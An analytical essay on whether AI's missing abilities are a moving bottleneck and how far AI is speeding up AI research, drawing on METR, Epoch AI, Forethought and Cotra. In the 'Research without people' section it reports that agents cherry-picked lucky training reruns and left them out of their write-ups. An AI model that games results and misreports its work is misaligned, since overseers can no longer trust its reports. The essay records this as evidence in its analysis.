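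Whether that counts as moving the goalposts depends on what the goal was. Patel gives the example of defining artificial general intelligence as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Someone who has used that definition since 2020 and only changed their mind about which ability will achieve it has corrected a forecast, but someone who said in 2020 that few-shot learning would amount to general intelligence, and now denies it, has moved the goal. Patel admits to something like this when he concludes that his earlier definition was too narrow. Employers can ignore the dispute, because calling an AI generally intelligent doesn't change what work it can do.

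### What people expected at the time

Patel's history would be more convincing if people had written down in advance that each ability would be enough. He wrote in 2025 about what he would have thought in 2020. Beren Millidge described the same pattern to Patel in September 2026, giving chess and hard mathematics as examples, but he was also looking back. Amodei recalled in 2025 that reasoning had once looked like a fundamental obstacle, but this shows only that people thought AI needed reasoning, not that they thought reasoning would be enough.

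*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) records what 25 researchers expected when interviewed in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with programming to doing research on its own. One researcher at a leading AI company said that a model that was really good at coding was "almost already very good at ML R&D", meaning research on machine learning. Within a year, agents were writing much of the code at such companies but did badly when given whole research projects to do alone. This fits Patel's pattern, although the researcher said "almost" and gave no date.

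A list of abilities made in advance would be a better test. Hendrycks and colleagues published one in 2025, with a score for each of ten abilities. If a model gets nearly full marks on all ten and employers still can't give it most office jobs, nobody can say that the missing ability was chosen in hindsight. If Khoja is right that a model has an even chance of scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, the result could come fairly soon.

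### What three cases can show

Three cases say little about a fourth. A simple rule for predicting from a short record, due to the mathematician Laplace, gives the chance that a pattern will continue after n cases out of n:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Since three earlier abilities weren't enough, the rule gives a 4 in 5 chance that the next won't be either. But it assumes that continual learning is much like the other three and that there will always be another missing ability.

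Now suppose the supply is limited. Someone has lost a key that is equally likely to be in any of five pockets. The first pocket has a 1 in 5 chance of containing it, but after three empty pockets, the fourth has a 1 in 2 chance. This person has the same record of three failures, but each failure makes success on the next try more likely.

We can't learn from the history of AI which comparison is better. As long as most office work still needs people, every ability that AI has acquired must have been insufficient, so the record would look the same whether AI lacked one more ability or many. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel about a cycle in which a new model amazes people, they call it general intelligence, and after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. He found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen. Millidge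 thought it unlikely that the cycle would continue until 2036, because reinforcement learning already improves models at some tasks they weren't trained on.

### Each ability may still have helped

An ability can fall short of automating office work and still make AI much more useful. Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as quickly as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as quickly as the pessimists did. Since then, usefulness seems to have sped up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

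So continual learning could still be worthwhile if another bottleneck follows it. Better learning could more than double the finance agent's share of good reports, even though formulas would then be the main limit.

Patel's own podcast may offer a small example. In an advertisement on the September episode, he says his team uses xAI's Grok Bot to match his notes to the right moments in an interview, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences, and propose clips. According to the advertisement, this saves his editors from sorting through hours of footage. The file gives the bot some of the memory that Patel had said models lacked. Yet in November he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. The advertisement was a paid message about a different model, but the two statements together are what one would expect if memory were a real limit and other limits appeared soon after it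 was eased.

### Why learning might break the pattern

Learning might differ from the earlier abilities because it is how people acquire most of the others. Reasoning helps an accountant work through a tax problem, but an accountant who learns well can also pick up new software, a client's habits and eventually a different profession. A model that learned this well might acquire the abilities it still lacks on its own.

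Patel makes this argument about robots in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. With very little training, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He concludes that the machines are good enough and that robotics mainly lacks a system that learns as people do. Without one, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. If Patel is right, solving learning would also largely solve physical skill, at least for work that existing robots can do.

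That is hard to reconcile with his forecast that other gaps will follow. Both can be true only if learning improves gradually, as Patel expects. A model in 2030 might learn much better than today's models but still too slowly to pick up everything else it needs.

AI has already become somewhat better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts at a board game. But board games give clear feedback, and some of the other things AI lacks depend on more than learning quickly.

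**Judgement.** An agent can learn from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and works out the cause. Schulman thinks weak judgement and poor self-checking hold back today's models. An agent with these weaknesses can draw the wrong lesson, as Opus 5 did when one failed gem led it to rule out combinations it had never tried. An agent therefore needs some judgement before it can learn usefully. A supervisor could supply that judgement at first, as with an apprentice. But even a better learner would have to wait ten years to find out whether a young scientist it backed was successful by then.

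**Trust.** An agent can earn trust by doing good work, and a firm can then copy the agent it trusts. Continual learning makes it harder to trust the copies, because they keep changing and become less alike. A firm may also need someone who holds a licence or can answer for a mistake in court, and an agent can't gain either status by learning.

**Private information.** An agent can't learn from files that a firm won't show it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. But many firms rely on private data for their advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

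Forethought expects AI companies to get around such refusals by paying very high prices or by training a separate model that only the refusing firm can use. The second option seems more plausible, because the firm would keep its advantage. But it would stop AI from combining what it learned at different firms, and the staff being recorded might object to training their replacement.

A good learner could therefore acquire many skills and some judgement, but it would still need people to give it permission, feedback and responsibility. The next bottleneck could be outside the model, and faster learning wouldn't necessarily ease it.

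### AI that does AI research

Even if several gaps remain, AI might help researchers close them quickly. Kokotajlo made this argument in reply to Patel in 2025. In November 2026, he said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and limitations such as the need for so much training data to "melt away relatively quickly". AI would then learn quickly from all sorts of experience.

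In December 2025, Patel had compared this plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume, because the plan relied on a million copies of a poor learner. By 13 November 2026, he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

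Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, and a new concept can matter more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can test by experiment. A model that is good at trying many ideas and combining existing ones could therefore make a lot of progress without inventing a profound theory.

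Patel argues that an AI with narrow skills could produce one with broad skills, because methods developed for one task can work on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then helped elsewhere. GPT-6 can't do a video editor's job, but it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Patel imagines automated researchers making as much progress in one year as AI made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

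Patel still thinks weak learning holds today's models back. He changed his mind about how long the weakness will last because he no longer thinks a model has to learn like a person to help discover how such learning works.

Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score requires someone to define a good one, and that most of the difficulty is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without being experts in law or medicine.

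This answers Wu fairly well for pre-training. It is less convincing for the skills models learn afterwards, where AI companies still pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks and judge the answers. A score on an unfamiliar video game also wouldn't show whether a model could tell that a client was unhappy.

### Twice the progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used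 to train models doesn't explain it.

The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

But the estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

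Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's abilities depend on how much computing the company uses to train it and on how efficiently its methods use that computing. Suppose that each normally contributes one unit of progress a year:

before: 1 from computing + 1 from better methods = 2

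after: 1 from computing + 3 from better methods = 4

If the contribution from computing stays the same, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of better methods = √(L × C)

With C fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

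A tenfold increase in labour that only doubles progress suggests that something else already limits AI research. In Cotra's formula, that limit is computing power, although extra labour always helps a little. Tasks are poorer substitutes for one another in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. If labour were a similarly poor substitute for experiments, adding more would eventually achieve almost nothing until the company got more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He takes the finding as strong evidence that companies will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

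METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks, which models already do best, and this is its main weakness as evidence on whether another bottleneck will follow. Doubling the rate of progress on these tasks doesn't show that models are acquiring judgement, or the ability to learn a particular client's habits, twice as fast.

### Research without people

Agents did much worse when they had to carry out research alone. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after pre-training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Automated researchers would have to discover methods of this kind to close the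 learning gap.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and some of its score came from changes outside the task. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would bring back the bottleneck in the invoice office.

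Newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that models still find both coming up with ideas and carrying them out difficult.

The test may be somewhat unfair to the agents. It compares them with a human method that researchers published because it worked, and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. It also covers only one problem, but a second study found similar weaknesses. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.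 The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, drifted from their instructions and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working.

These findings are compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, people could choose the questions and reject bad results while AI sped up the work in between. In the other two studies, AI had to do everything. Anthropic's researchers also had newer models, some unreleased, and probably far more computing power. Together, the results suggest that AI already makes researchers much faster and that human judgement could become the limit on further speedup. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

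### Could data be the next limit?

A shortage of suitable data might slow automated research or stop its results from spreading to other jobs. Forethought looked for such limits and concluded that they would delay rapid progress but not prevent it.

AI learned today's research methods from a vast amount of human writing, including millions of posts, tutorials and programs about the transformer. If AI invented a replacement for the transformer, there would be only a few write-ups of it at first, and a model that needs many examples would understand it poorly. This is a milder version of Patel's old objection, since an AI that learns poorly would be slower to find better ways of learning. Forethought expects AI to get round the problem by generating its own examples, at some cost.

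Another problem is data quality. Companies can improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once models are better than the experts, AI will have to produce demonstrations better than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is harder but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it.

Forethought's main argument is that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take AI 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but progress still accelerates.

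The conclusion assumes that the delay lengthens each step by the same factor. If the first step took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if it became harder and harder for AI to improve on its own best examples. Forethought doesn't expect this, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time the whole process takes.

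It gives more weight to two other possible bottlenecks. A lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few good records of how researchers decide what to try. A shortage of computing power could also stop progress from accelerating, since some new methods work well only in larger training runs. Forethought suggests that this might halve the return to research effort. Halving Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency would give about 0.54, well below the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating.

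If automated research produces a system that learns as efficiently as people do, Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. Learning methods generalise better than the networks they train. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Human learning evolved on the savanna but also works for string theory. This is a good reason to think that a better learning method would work in an accountant's office even if AI developed it on computer games. It gives less support to the one-year estimate, because the accountant's employer would still have to share its records, accept the risk of mistakes and decide to use the system.

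### How long the next limits might last

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress with fixed amounts of computing power and real-world data. Erdil told Patel that this had a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

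Full automation is a demanding standard, so AI could take over much office work well before Erdil's date of 2040. Even so, that date leaves time for several more bottlenecks. Patel could also be right that new limits will keep appearing, but employers might hardly notice them if automated researchers removed them as quickly as Kokotajlo expects today's limitations to disappear.

Their forecasts for 2027 differ enough to provide an early test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Mastering unfamiliar video games is close to one of Patel's proposed measures of general progress, so Erdil seems to expect AI to do very well on something like that measure more than a decade before it can do every job.
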